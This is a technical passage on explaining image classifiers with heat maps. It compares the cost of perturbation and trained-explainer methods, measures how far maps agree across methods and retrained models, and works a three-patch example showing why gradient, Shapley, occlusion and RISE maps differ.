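Fel and colleagues reduce the number of runs for Sobol indices by combining their quasi-Monte Carlo masks with an efficient formula known as the Jansen estimator. The procedure starts with two lists of $N$ masks, A and B. For each cell $i$, the software copies list A and replaces only the value of that cell with its value in list B. Any difference between the score of a mask in A and the score of its altered copy must then come from cell $i$:

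$$S_{T_i} \approx \frac{1}{2N\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(f(A_n) - f\big(A_n^{(i)}\big)\Big)^2.$$

In the photograph of two boxers, either dog is enough for a score of 1. Redrawing the left dog's cell therefore changes the score only if the cell switches between shown and hidden while the right dog is hidden. If the masks show or hide each dog with equal probability, this happens in a quarter of the pairs. The total index is half of that quarter divided by the score's variance of 3/16, which is ⅔.

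The two original lists and the $d$ altered ones contain $N(d+2)$ masks. A grid of 11 by 11 cells ($d = 121$) therefore needs 492 runs for $N = 4$ and 3,936 for $N = 32$, compared with the 8,000 masks often used in RISE. Fel and colleagues claim that their explanations are at least as good as those of earlier methods, with at most half as many forward passes. A small $N$ needs the fewest runs, but each index then depends on very few comparisons, since with $N = 4$ the estimate for a cell averages only four squared differences.

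HSIC gets more information from each run. When every mask leaves half of the cells visible, each score provides information about all of them, whereas each altered Sobol list is used to measure one cell. Novello and colleagues compare the number of runs needed for an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$. The classical way of estimating Sobol indices takes $p^2$ runs, newer designs take $p(d+2)$, where $d$ is the number of cells, and HSIC takes only $p$. With $p = 100$ and $d = 49$, that is 10,000, 5,100 and 100 runs. The actual errors can still differ, since HSIC and Sobol indices are different quantities with different constants in front of $1/\sqrt{p}$.

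After the runs, HSIC compares every pair of masks, but this is simple arithmetic on numbers the software already has. The same runs also provide the values for pairs of patches. Novello and colleagues report that the method is up to eight times faster than the best earlier black-box methods and just as faithful. With few masks, however, the HSIC estimate is biased. It can't be negative, so chance differences give even an irrelevant patch a small positive value.

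Two methods need less computation than Score-CAM. gScoreCAM uses a backward pass to find the feature maps with the largest gradients and tests only those. If it keeps 300 of 2,048 feature maps, it skips about 85% of the masked runs, but it can miss a feature whose gradient is small because the score has saturated. ReciproCAM needs only 49 partial runs, but it measures the effect of each cell instead of each feature.

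### Training a second network

Trained explainers move computation from each photograph to a training phase. During training, the second network produces heat maps for many photographs, the original classifier runs on masked copies of those photographs, and the training procedure adjusts the second network to reduce a loss.

**Dabkowski and Gal** trained an early explainer of this kind in 2017. It predicts a mask that keeps the class score high for the visible part of the image and low for the rest, and its training penalizes large or ragged masks. In effect, the network learns to predict the result of a search like the one in meaningful perturbations.

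**FastSHAP**, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns to predict Shapley values without seeing any examples of them. It relies on the same regression as KernelSHAP, but trains one network $\phi$ for all photographs instead of fitting a separate linear model to each:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(u_x(S) - u_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

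Here $u_x(S)$ is the score of photograph $x$ with only the parts $S$ visible, and the sets $S$ appear with the frequencies that lead to Shapley values. The method also makes each photograph's values add up to the correct total. In the photograph of two boxers, the two relevant sets show one dog each, and both score 1. If the network predicts 0.8 for the left dog and 0.2 for the right, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. Predicting 0.5 for each lowers the average to 0.25, the smallest possible. The network therefore learns the Shapley values, although its error never reaches zero.

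**ViT Shapley** applies this approach to vision transformers. It first trains a copy of the classifier to handle missing patches, then trains the explainer on the copy's scores, so the Shapley values describe the copy rather than the original classifier.

**Stalder and colleagues** train a segmentation network that outputs a separate mask for every class at once. The four terms of their loss favour small, smooth masks that let the classifier recognise the labelled classes in the visible part of the image and leave it as uncertain as possible about the rest. The resulting masks are class-specific. When they showed VGG-16 only the area marked for "cat", the average probability of "cat" was 61%, compared with 73% for the full photographs and 44% with Grad-CAM's mask. With the mask for "dog" on the same photographs, the probability of "cat" fell to 6%.

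These masks may partly show where the object is rather than what the classifier used, because the explainer is trained with the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer may sometimes have learned to detect an object better than the classifier does. But it can also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. In one photograph without a bottle, the explainer marked an area for "bottle", and the classifier gave that class a probability of over 60%.

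**AHA**, the explainer by Schinagl and colleagues, trains directly on deletion and insertion scores. These scores depend only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. Sorting is a problem for training, because a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the order unchanged, so the derivative is zero. AHA therefore replaces it with a soft version:

1. Divide the heat map into a grid of between 7 and 28 cells per side, chosen at random, and average the values in each cell.
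2. Compare each cell's average with evenly spaced target values for first place, second place and so on, and add some random noise.
3. Turn the comparisons into a table of partial ranks, in which every row and every column adds up to 1. A cell might be 80% in first place and 20% in second.
4. Use the partial ranks to remove and restore cells gradually, run the classifier at 16 stages, and adjust the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

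The random grids and a penalty on isolated peaks make it harder for the explainer to exploit individual pixels. The explainer also builds on DINOv3, a large vision model whose weights stay fixed. Its maps follow the outlines of objects closely, but some of that precision may come from object features DINOv3 has learned rather than from the classifier.

### When does the training pay off?

A trained explainer saves time once the user has made enough maps. If training takes $T$ seconds, the old method takes $t_{\text{old}}$ seconds per image and the explainer $t_{\text{new}}$, the break-even point is

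$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}.$$

Stalder and colleagues needed up to 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds, to train their explainer on VOC-2007. For ResNet-50, RISE took 13.2 seconds per image and the trained explainer took 0.05, so the explainer takes less total time than RISE, including training, after about 3,300 images. It takes less total time than extremal perturbations after about 530 images. It never takes less than Grad-CAM on this dataset, because it is no faster per image.

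On COCO, training took longer, up to two days, so the method saves time over RISE only when there are more than about 13,000 images to explain. Stalder and colleagues had more than 41,000 test images. RISE would have taken more than six days to explain them all, compared with two days of training and about half an hour for the maps.

Schinagl and colleagues report that AHA breaks even with MDA after about 1,200 images, with TIS after 14,000 and with ViT-CX after 19,000. These figures count training as 4.5 hours, although it ran on four GPUs and the other methods ran on one. Counting the time of every GPU multiplies the break-even points by four, to about 4,800, 56,000 and 77,000 images. Training also used a different model of GPU. Halving the number of removal stages would lower the break-even points, because it cut training to about two hours with only a small loss of quality.

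The calculation assumes that the two kinds of map are interchangeable, which is reasonable for FastSHAP and KernelSHAP because they estimate the same quantity, but less reasonable for RISE and a trained mask. A developer who changes the classifier may also have to retrain the explainer, so comparing ten versions of a model could require training the explainer ten times.

### How good are AHA's maps?

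On the 50,000 validation images, with ViT-B/16 and the predicted class, AHA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473. Grad-CAM scored 0.212 on this measure, integrated gradients 0.369, LeGrad 0.400 and MDA 0.456. TIS scored higher than AHA, at 0.496, but took over 70 times as long. Three refinement steps on each image raised AHA's score to 0.527, the highest in the comparison. These scores are averages over black, grey and blurred baselines.

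AHA is trained on the same measure used to evaluate it, so a good result shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the maps are faithful in any other sense. The same is true of MDA.

Schinagl and colleagues reply with tests that AHA wasn't trained on. On 5,000 images, they used MAS, which accounts for the size of the heat-map values as well as their order, and ROAD, which fills removed areas with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels.

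| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA, no refinement | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

AHA also beats TIS on both new tests, so its advantage isn't confined to the exact measure it trained on. However, both tests remove or restore pixels according to the heat map, and AHA's lead on ROAD is only 0.012, compared with 0.151 on the original measure. On the full validation set, TIS beat AHA in a test that dims each photograph according to its heat map, with an average drop in the class score of 11.2%, compared with 15.9% for AHA and 12.5% for AHA with refinement.

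They also reply that AHA's maps match object outlines about as well as MDA's and better than TIS's and ViT-CX's. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

In a further experiment, Schinagl and colleagues made a classifier rely on something other than the object. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained ViT-B/16 further, until it recognised all sunglasses photographs with the circle. They then applied an explainer trained on the original classifier to the changed one. Its first map highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. During five refinement steps, which run the changed classifier on masked copies of the image, the highlight moved to the circle. An explainer trained on the changed classifier might have highlighted the circle in its first map, but one that hasn't been retrained can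 keep producing maps that reflect the original classifier.

Schinagl and colleagues also used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. Its insertion score minus deletion score was 0.650, 9% below the 0.715 of the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. They present this as a practical advantage, since a developer may not need to retrain the explainer for every related model. It also suggests that much of what the explainer learns is which parts of an object are usually evidence for its class, rather than how a particular classifier works.

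## How far apart are the maps in practice?

A user can replace a heat map that takes a lot of computation with one that takes little only if the two agree. But two maps of the same photograph can differ because the user switched methods, the same method drew different random masks, or the developer retrained the model. Someone who compares last month's Grad-CAM map with a RISE map of this month's retrained model can't tell which of these changes caused a difference.

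### Measuring agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists from three US companies about how they compare explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

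Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods each assign a value to four regions of the photograph of the dog and the cat, and the ranks go by size, ignoring the sign:

| Region | Map A | Rank in A | Map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog's body | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Cat | −2 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Sofa | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |

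Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $i$ and there are $n$ regions without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Here the regions' ranks differ by 0, 2, 0 and 2, so $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. The maps correlate weakly even though the dog's face ranks first in both.

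| Measure | What it counts | Maps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ overlap (feature agreement) | Share of the top $k$ regions that both maps have in common | 1 for $k=1$, ⅔ for $k=3$ |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ that also have the same rank | ⅔ for $k=3$ |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both maps have in common with the same sign | ⅓ for $k=3$ |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top $k$ with the same rank and sign | ⅓ for $k=3$ |
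| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of regions in the same order | ½ |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.2 |

An overlap of ⅔ is the lowest possible score, because any two sets of three regions out of four share at least two. Pairwise agreement averages ½ for unrelated maps. Ranking the regions by signed value moves the cat to last place in map A and raises the correlation to 0.4.

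### Different methods on the same model

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For images, they used a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which includes outlines of the objects. LIME and KernelSHAP used the outlined areas as their superpixels, while the gradient methods gave a value to every pixel.

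LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, top-$k$ overlap of 0.95, sign agreement of 0.92 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over all pixels, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

These results differ partly because the methods rank different units. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked copies of the photograph, and here they probably ranked only a few areas per photograph, whereas the gradient methods ranked tens of thousands of pixels. A pixel-level correlation also ignores distance. If two maps both cover the dog's ear with scattered dots, but one map's dots fall on pixels next to the other's, the correlation can be close to zero although the maps look alike. Averaging both maps over patches first would distinguish this case from two maps that highlight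 different objects.

The image tests didn't compare a superpixel method with a pixel method, so they don't show how much a LIME map differs from an integrated-gradients map. They also left out Grad-CAM.

On tabular data, the methods formed clearer groups. On COMPAS, which contains seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. The first two methods disagreed strongly with the other two. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 facts about each loan applicant.

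The methods grouped differently for a text classifier that sorted news sentences by topic, where the gradient methods correlated better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both explanations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features.

Sarpong and Commey summarise these results as a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the correlations for images alone range from 0.001 to 0.90.

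### How practitioners choose between them

In a separate online study by Krishna and colleagues, 13 academics and 12 people from industry each compared five pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants. For each pair of methods, participants saw the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. Even so, they said in 68% of their responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

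When participants saw methods disagree, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model.

The study also asked whether respondents had noticed explanations disagreeing in their own work, and 14 of 19 had. Seven of the 14 followed personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm or the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve disagreements, and two relied on a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore refers to 12 people. In the study, none of them chose between heat maps of an image.

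### Comparing the methods with known effects

Two methods can agree because they share the same error. Koenen and Wright therefore simulated data with known effects, in which the outcome was

$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\beta_1 + \ldots + g(X_p)\beta_p + \varepsilon.$$

The function $g$ sets the shape of the effects, $\beta_j$ sets the strength of each one, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Fully connected networks were trained on such data, and the values each method gave a feature were correlated with its true effects, $g(x_j)\beta_j$, across 1,000 test cases.

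In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. The features in each test case were ranked by absolute value to check whether those 10 ranked highest.

| Methods | Correlation with the true effects | Finding the features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Around zero, or negative for yes/no features | Nearly perfect for linear effects |
| Gradient times input, LRP with the epsilon rule | High for linear effects, lower for others | Weak for non-linear effects |
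| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, with average values as the baseline | High | Clearly weaker than the Shapley-based methods |
| Expected gradients, DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over many baselines) | High, including for weak effects | Reliable, and better than the gradient for non-linear effects with enough data |

The plain gradient is among the worst methods on one test and among the best on the other. When effects are linear, a feature's gradient is about the same in every case, so it can't show how the feature's contribution varies from case to case. It still distinguishes features that have an effect from those that don't.

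Two methods can also correlate perfectly across cases and still rank the features of one case differently. Suppose feature 1 adds $2x$ to the score and averages 5, while feature 2 adds $x$ and averages 0. In a case where the features have values of 5.1 and 1, a baseline of zero gives them shares of 10.2 and 1, which ranks feature 1 first. A baseline of average values gives shares of 0.2 and 1, which ranks feature 2 first. Yet feature 1's shares under the two baselines differ by 10 in every case, so their correlation across cases is 1. Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement between methods to such differences in baseline.

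This reply to Krishna and colleagues is less reassuring for images. Someone looking at a heat map compares pixels within one photograph, so differences in how the methods rank those pixels remain visible even when the methods agree about each pixel across many photographs. The simulations also used independent features whose effects simply add up, unlike the pixels of a photograph.

### Another run of the same method

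The random error in methods such as RISE and SmoothGrad limits how closely two runs can agree. If the true values in a map have variance $V$ and the random error has variance $s^2$, two runs correlate at about

$$r = \frac{V}{V + s^2}.$$

In the earlier RISE example, 4,000 masks gave a standard error of about 0.009. If the true values of the patches have a standard deviation of 0.02, two runs will correlate at about 0.83. With 1,000 masks, the standard error doubles and the correlation falls to about 0.55. A noise-free map of the same quantity would correlate with a 1,000-mask run at only $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$. It is therefore useful to run a random method twice before comparing it with another method.

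Random error probably explains little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured, because they used either enough samples for the explanations to stop changing noticeably or far more than usual. For images, they used 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 100 masked copies for LIME and KernelSHAP, whose values had settled by about 50 copies. For COMPAS, 128 masks covered every combination of the seven features, so KernelSHAP computed exact Shapley values.

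### Another trained copy of the model

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) kept the heat-map method fixed and changed the model. To test what they call repeatability, they trained the network InceptionV3 twice on chest X-rays, from different random starting points, and compared the two copies' maps of the same X-ray. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 and a different architecture, DenseNet-121. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which combines brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

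| Condition in the X-rays | Comparison | Lowest of eight methods | Highest of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.643 (XRAI) |
| Pneumothorax | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.487 (XRAI) |
| Pneumonia | Two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Pneumonia | InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) | 0.754 (XRAI) |

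Part of XRAI's lead may come from its segments, which depend on the X-ray and so are the same for both models. XRAI's maps also stayed fairly similar when Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, so high repeatability doesn't guarantee that a map depends on what the model learned.

They also compared the maps with the outputs of networks trained directly to locate the disease. For pneumothorax, the outputs of two such networks had a similarity of 0.976. This is a demanding standard for the maps, because those networks learned from the same outlines, whereas two classifiers may reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. The outlined areas are also small, so both outputs are probably mostly empty, which raises their similarity.

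Maps from different trained versions of the same model can also agree poorly on photographs of the retina. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps across five trained versions of each glaucoma classifier. The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

Retraining only the end of a network changes the maps much less. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six pretrained networks and trained a small final part for each, ten times, to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They kept the rest of each network fixed. The Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, depending on the network, and the LIME maps between 0.76 and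 0.88.

Maps with these correlations can still differ in their brightest areas. For DenseNet161, which had the 0.78 correlation, the brightest 5% of pixels had an overlap of 0.41 (the area bright in both maps divided by the area bright in either), so two of its maps shared only about 58% of their brightest pixels.

Agreement between different networks was much weaker. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately at best, and LIME maps mostly correlated weakly. Maps from a method that masks small squares around each pixel had correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19.

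Networks with similar accuracy can produce different maps because they use different evidence. The predictions of VGG16 and VGG19 correlated with human authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, comparable to some of the other networks. But once Re Depaolini and Hasson accounted for people's ratings of image quality, these correlations almost disappeared. The two networks were apparently picking up on quality, so their maps should differ from those of networks that also detected something specific to authenticity.

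### Which model has the most stable maps?

The answer can depend on the method that draws the maps. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps from before and after fine-tuning for three networks that classify chest X-rays. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. For the overlap, they scaled each map from 0 to 1 and counted values above 0.2 as bright. They also correlated the full maps:

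| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The most stable network, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability must name the method, and they want companies to name it when they submit medical software to regulators.

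Their results suggest that such a claim should also include the measure used. They describe ResNet50V2 as unstable with both methods because its maps have the lowest overlap, but those maps also have the highest correlation with both. The low threshold of 0.2 may explain part of this conflict. If most of each map lies above it, the overlap is high even when the pattern within the bright area has changed.

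## Why do the methods give different maps for the same prediction?

Two methods can give different maps for the same prediction, even when both calculate their maps exactly, because they calculate different quantities. For a model with three inputs, we can work out every quantity by hand.

### One score, seven answers

Suppose a photograph consists of three patches with brightness $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The class score is

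$$F(a, b, c) = \min(a + b,\, 1) + 0.5c.$$

The model adds up the brightness of the first two patches and caps the total at 1. The photograph scores $\min(1.5, 1) + 0 = 1$ and a black image scores 0. The baseline is black unless stated otherwise.

The gradient is $(0, 0, 0.5)$. Since $a + b$ is well above 1, a slight change to $a$ or $b$ leaves the first term at 1. Brightening $c$ raises the score by half the increase in brightness. Gradient times input is $(0, 0, 0)$, because $c$, the only patch with a non-zero derivative, has a brightness of 0.

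Integrated gradients starts from black and brightens all the patches in proportion. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $a + b = 1.5\alpha$, so the derivatives for $a$ and $b$ are 1 until $\alpha = 2/3$ and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 2/3 over the whole path, so $a$ gets $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ and $b$ gets $0.5 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. Patch $c$ gets 0 because it stays at its baseline value.

For occlusion, blackening $a$ leaves only $b$ and lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Blackening $b$ changes nothing, because $a$ alone gives a score of 1. Blackening $c$ also changes nothing, because it is already black. The map is $(0.5, 0, 0)$.

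A patch's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the patches can appear. If $a$ appears before $b$, $a$ adds 1 and $b$ adds nothing. If $b$ appears first, each adds 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for $a$, 0.25 for $b$ and 0 for $c$.

RISE gives each patch the average score over the masks that show it. Here, each patch is visible in half of the masks. With $a$ visible, the score is always 1. With $b$ visible, it is 1 or 0.5, depending on $a$, so the average is 0.75. Patch $c$ does not affect the score, so it gets the average over all four combinations of $a$ and $b$, which is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$.

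A search for the smallest region that keeps the score at 1 returns $a$ alone.

| Method | Map for $(a, b, c)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.5) | How fast would the score rise if this patch became slightly brighter? |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 0) | What would this patch have added if the score had always changed at its present rate? |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | How much did this patch add while the whole image brightened evenly from black? |
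| Occlusion | (0.5, 0, 0) | How far does the score fall if only this patch turns black? |
| Shapley value | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | How much does this patch add, on average, if the patches appear in random order? |
| RISE | (1, 0.75, 0.625) | What is the average score when this patch is visible and the others are visible half of the time? |
| Smallest sufficient region | $a$ | Which patches are enough to keep the score? |

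With a white baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion both give $(0, 0, -0.5)$. Integrated gradients follows a path from the white image, which scores 1.5, to the photograph. Along that path $a + b$ stays at 1.5 or more, so only the darkening of $c$ lowers the score. Occlusion replaces one patch at a time with white, and only replacing $c$ changes the score, raising it from 1 to 1.5.

A user asking whether the model uses $c$ could therefore get either answer. The black patch adds nothing to the score compared with a black image, but the model does respond to the patch's brightness, and a white patch in its place would raise the score.

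### Five choices

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that a method makes, often without stating them. Each choice can change the map of the three patches on its own:

| Choice | Question | Effect on the three patches |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a part to be absent? | Shapley values of (0.375, 0.125, 0) or (0.25, 0.25, 0), as explained below |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) against black and (0, 0, −0.5) against white |
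| Path | By what route from the reference to the photograph? | Brightening $a$ first gives (1, 0, 0), and brightening $b$ first gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count? | LIME gives (0.75, 0.25, 0) if all masked copies count equally, and (0.5, 0, 0) if only the full photograph and copies with one patch hidden count |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers? | The epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives (0, 0, 0), and DeepLIFT gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) |

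The choice of value function affects the Shapley values when patches are related. Suppose $a$ is black in half of the training photographs and white in the other half, $b$ is always half as bright as $a$, and $c$ is always black. If the software fills hidden patches from random training photographs, the Shapley values are 0.375 for $a$ and 0.125 for $b$. If it uses only fills that fit the visible patches, $a$ must be white whenever $b$ is visible at 0.5. Seeing either patch then guarantees a score of 1, so each gets 0.25.

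The attributions from the two paths that brighten one patch at a time average to $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, the Shapley values. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are always averages of the attributions from such paths.

The conservation rule's calculation depends on how the network computes the score. A ReLU network could compute the first term as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. For the photograph, this ReLU outputs 0, so the epsilon rule assigns it no relevance and the whole score goes to the constant 1. DeepLIFT compares the ReLU's output with its output of 1 for the black image, and assigns $a$ and $b$ each a share of the difference.

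### Does a disagreement say anything about the model?

Sarpong and Commey conclude from these choices that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. They write that any other disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". Their principle leaves out the conservation rule, although it is on their own list and can change a map by itself.

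A black-baseline map that highlights $a$ and a white-baseline map that highlights $c$ don't contradict each other, and neither method has failed. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients assigns half the score to each input when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1, 0)$, because only $x_2$ then changes.

Taken literally, however, the principle is too strong. Occlusion and Shapley values can use the same black fill but different sets of masked copies. Here, occlusion gives patch $a$ a value of 0.5, while its Shapley value is 0.75. If the score were a sum of separate effects, one per patch, the two values would be equal, so $a$ must interact with another patch. The lower occlusion value shows that the patches partly duplicate each other. For a product such as $x_1 x_2$, where both inputs are needed, occlusion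 gives the larger value.

Changing the baseline can also be informative. Patch $c$ gets 0 against black and −0.5 against white, and the difference of 0.5 is how much the score rises when $c$ turns from black to white.

Conversely, two methods can share all four choices and still disagree uninformatively. With the same black fill and the same masked copies, RISE gives $(1, 0.75, 0.625)$ and equally weighted LIME gives $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$. With these masks, each RISE value is the average score plus half the LIME value, so the results differ only because the two methods summarise the scores differently. Covert and colleagues treat this summary as a separate choice, but it isn't one of the five.

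*GRANITE* (2026) supports the view that disagreement can reflect the model. It attributes disagreement to interactions between features and statistical dependence between them, and finds that explanations agree when both are absent. To reduce the disagreement, it divides the possible inputs into regions where these effects are small and explains the model within each region.

The three patches show how this can work. When $a + b$ is at least 1, the score is $1 + 0.5c$. The photograph, the white image and every image that the methods use to compare them lie in this region, so integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give $(0, 0, -0.5)$. With a black baseline, the methods disagree because the score stops rising partway to the photograph. Finding such regions would be much harder for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values than for three patches. Staying within one region also doesn't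 make a gradient match a share of the score, since the two differ even for a linear model.

A disagreement between two maps can therefore be evidence about the model, but only once the user has worked out what the difference between the quantities the two methods measure means. Until then, the user can't tell from the disagreement which map is wrong.

### Linear fits to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as versions of one procedure. Each method alters the input $x_0$ at random and finds the simple function $g$ that best imitates the model $f$ on the altered copies:

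$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the allowed functions, here the linear ones, and the weights of the best function form the map. The random alteration $\xi$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$.

| Method | Altered copies | What $g$ has to match |
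|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Scores |
| Gradient times input | The photograph dimmed by a vanishing amount | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The photograph dimmed by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One part singled out at a time | Scores |
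| LIME | Random parts hidden, with more weight on copies close to the original | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random parts hidden, with Shapley weights | Scores |

When $g$ has to match gradients under a squared error, its best weights are the average gradient. Integrated gradients uses the gradient of the score with respect to the patches' dimming factors. For the three patches, this gradient is $(1, 0.5, 0)$ in copies dimmed to less than two-thirds of full brightness and zero in the rest, so the average is $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$, as before.

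Methods with different losses can still produce the same map. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise instead of hiding parts, and Han and colleagues cite a proof that its expected result equals SmoothGrad's. Their framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation, deconvnet or DeepLIFT. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) covers more methods with a different framework, based on interaction effects between inputs.

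Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this description. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any simple function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve when approximating $f$. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation's error is at least that large and building a neighbourhood that contains it.

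For the three patches, the gradient corresponds to the function $1 + 0.5c$, which is exact as long as $a + b \geq 1$. For a black image, this function gives 1, but the true score is 0. The best linear function over all brightness values, $0.25 + 0.5(a + b) + 0.5c$, is still off by 0.25 in places, so every linear explanation of this model has an error of at least 0.25 somewhere.

The theorem doesn't show that this bad neighbourhood is one the user cares about. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee that there is any error.

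Han and colleagues argue that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous inputs, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, or a version of integrated gradients without the multiplication. For the three patches, that version gives the average derivatives along the path, $(2/3, 2/3, 0.5)$.

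Koenen and Wright use the opposite standard. They argue that an ideal method should give each feature of a linear model a value proportional to its weight times its input, and that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide up the score. As the example of the two investments showed, neither standard is correct for every purpose.

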